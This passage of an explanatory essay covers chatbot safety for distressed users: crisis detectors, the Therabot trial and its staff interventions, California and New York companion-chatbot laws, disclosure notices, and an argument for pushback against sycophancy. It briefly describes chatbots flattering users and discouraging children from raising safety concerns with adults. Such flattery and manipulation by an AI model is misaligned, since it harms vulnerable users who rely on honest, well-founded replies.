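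Withholding judgement can be a mistake. If the cleaner writes that her partner hit her, it would be cruel for the chatbot to reply that it has heard only one side, and that reply would probably stop her from saying more. The chatbot can treat her as someone who may be in danger without deciding what happened.

### Detectors and the people behind them

A separate detector doesn't have to please the user, so it can check for danger while the main model stays warm. In the Ash audit, though, the main model gave crisis resources in nearly all of the confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, which is a good reason to keep both. Detectors find only the dangers their designers chose to look for, and they also raise false alarms, which far outnumbered the correct ones in the invented example of a million conversations.

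Someone also has to act on an alarm. The best evidence about a chatbot with people ready to step in comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot, a therapy chatbot, for four weeks and the rest to a waiting list.

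Depression scores in the Therabot group fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale, compared with 2.6 in the waiting-list group. Four weeks after treatment ended, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Symptoms of anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. These are substantial benefits for people who were unwell at the start.

Participants also rated their *therapeutic alliance* with Therabot, meaning their bond with it and their agreement with it on the goals and tasks of treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) says they could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a professional. The trial had no group with human therapists, so this comparison relies on ratings from other studies. A high alliance rating is also closer to a measure of how understood participants felt than of how accurately Therabot understood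 them.

According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the researchers suggest that Therabot succeeded because it drew on established psychotherapies, was available at any time, and could hold natural, personalised conversations. People on the waiting list had none of these, so the trial can't show which mattered, or how much feeling understood contributed. People who knew they had received treatment may also have expected to improve.

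Staff checked Therabot's messages after it sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice, a total of 28 interventions for 106 users. At the same rate, a service with a million equally unwell users would need about 264,000 interventions. A general chatbot would need fewer per user, but the trial is not evidence for a cheaper product without the staff.

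Handing a user over to another person can also go wrong if that person is part of the danger. If the cleaner's chatbot alerted someone at her home address, the alert might reach her partner. Some users also take a referral as a sign that the chatbot has stopped listening, so developers should test ways to refer users without ending the conversation.

### What the law requires

Two American states require companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users. California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025) bars these chatbots from engaging with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. New York's law (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025) explicitly requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect such statements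 and to refer users to crisis services when they detect one. Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, reports that the law took effect in November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

In September 2026 California added SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It keeps the protocol for all users and adds duties towards children from July 2027. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that operators would have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is looser, letting an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat either notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The requirement to notify a parent applies only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child.

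Beyond its rules on crises, the new law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of a child, flattering the child excessively, or discouraging the child from taking a safety concern to an appropriate adult. These rules address some of what Raine's parents allege.

Both states' general duties depend on what a user "expresses", so it is unclear how far they cover the hints that chatbots miss most often. Neither duty covers violence from a partner. From July 2027, California operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. A high number could mean good detection, many false alarms or many users, and it doesn't measure how many people the system missed.

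### Telling users the limits

New York also requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours during a long one, according to Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026). The notice could help someone who has begun to think the chatbot is alive. It would probably do little for the cleaner, who already knows the chatbot isn't human. In one of the experiments on endorsement, an AI label did not reduce the advice's influence.

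A more useful notice would state what information the chatbot lacks. "I'm only going on two sentences, so I may have this wrong" is specific to this reply and gives her a reason to add more. People may stop reading a warning that appears under every message, so the notice would work best on replies that really are guesses.

### The case for friction

These changes mostly try to make a warm chatbot safer. Anat Perry's *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, instead defends the pushback that people get from one another. Hearing a friend say "you were unfair to her" may be unpleasant, but without such friends people can go on hurting others without knowing it. Neuroscience News quotes Perry's view that solutions to chatbots' lack of pushback "are unlikely to arise organically from current market incentives", because measures of engagement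 reward something else.

The argument is weaker for people who have nobody to push back. Nearly 75% of Therabot's users were getting no other mental health treatment, according to The Brighter Side of News' *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide 'gold-standard' care*. They may have had friends, but some people have nobody to talk to except a chatbot. The waiting list is a poor comparison for finding out why Therabot worked, but it is quite a good one for these people, and Therabot's users did better than people on the list. The cleaner, however, already has more than enough friction at home.

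This is a good argument against taking chatbots away from isolated people, but it doesn't justify giving them one that only agrees. Therabot followed established therapies, and staff monitored it. People with no one else to talk to have no one else to notice what the chatbot missed, so they need it to question and disagree with them more than other users do. But the disagreement has to be well founded, because a chatbot that has heard only one side of a story is guessing as much when it disagrees for the sake of balance as when it agrees.

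A redesigned chatbot also has to keep its users. People tend to prefer sycophantic systems, and someone who finds a careful chatbot cold can easily switch to a more flattering one. Some caution may drive few users away, because Yu and Rau found that trust was highest for neutral or mildly affirming replies. A trial of any of these changes should follow the people who quit as well as those who stay, because a chatbot that drove away its most distressed users in the first week could otherwise look safer at the end of the month.
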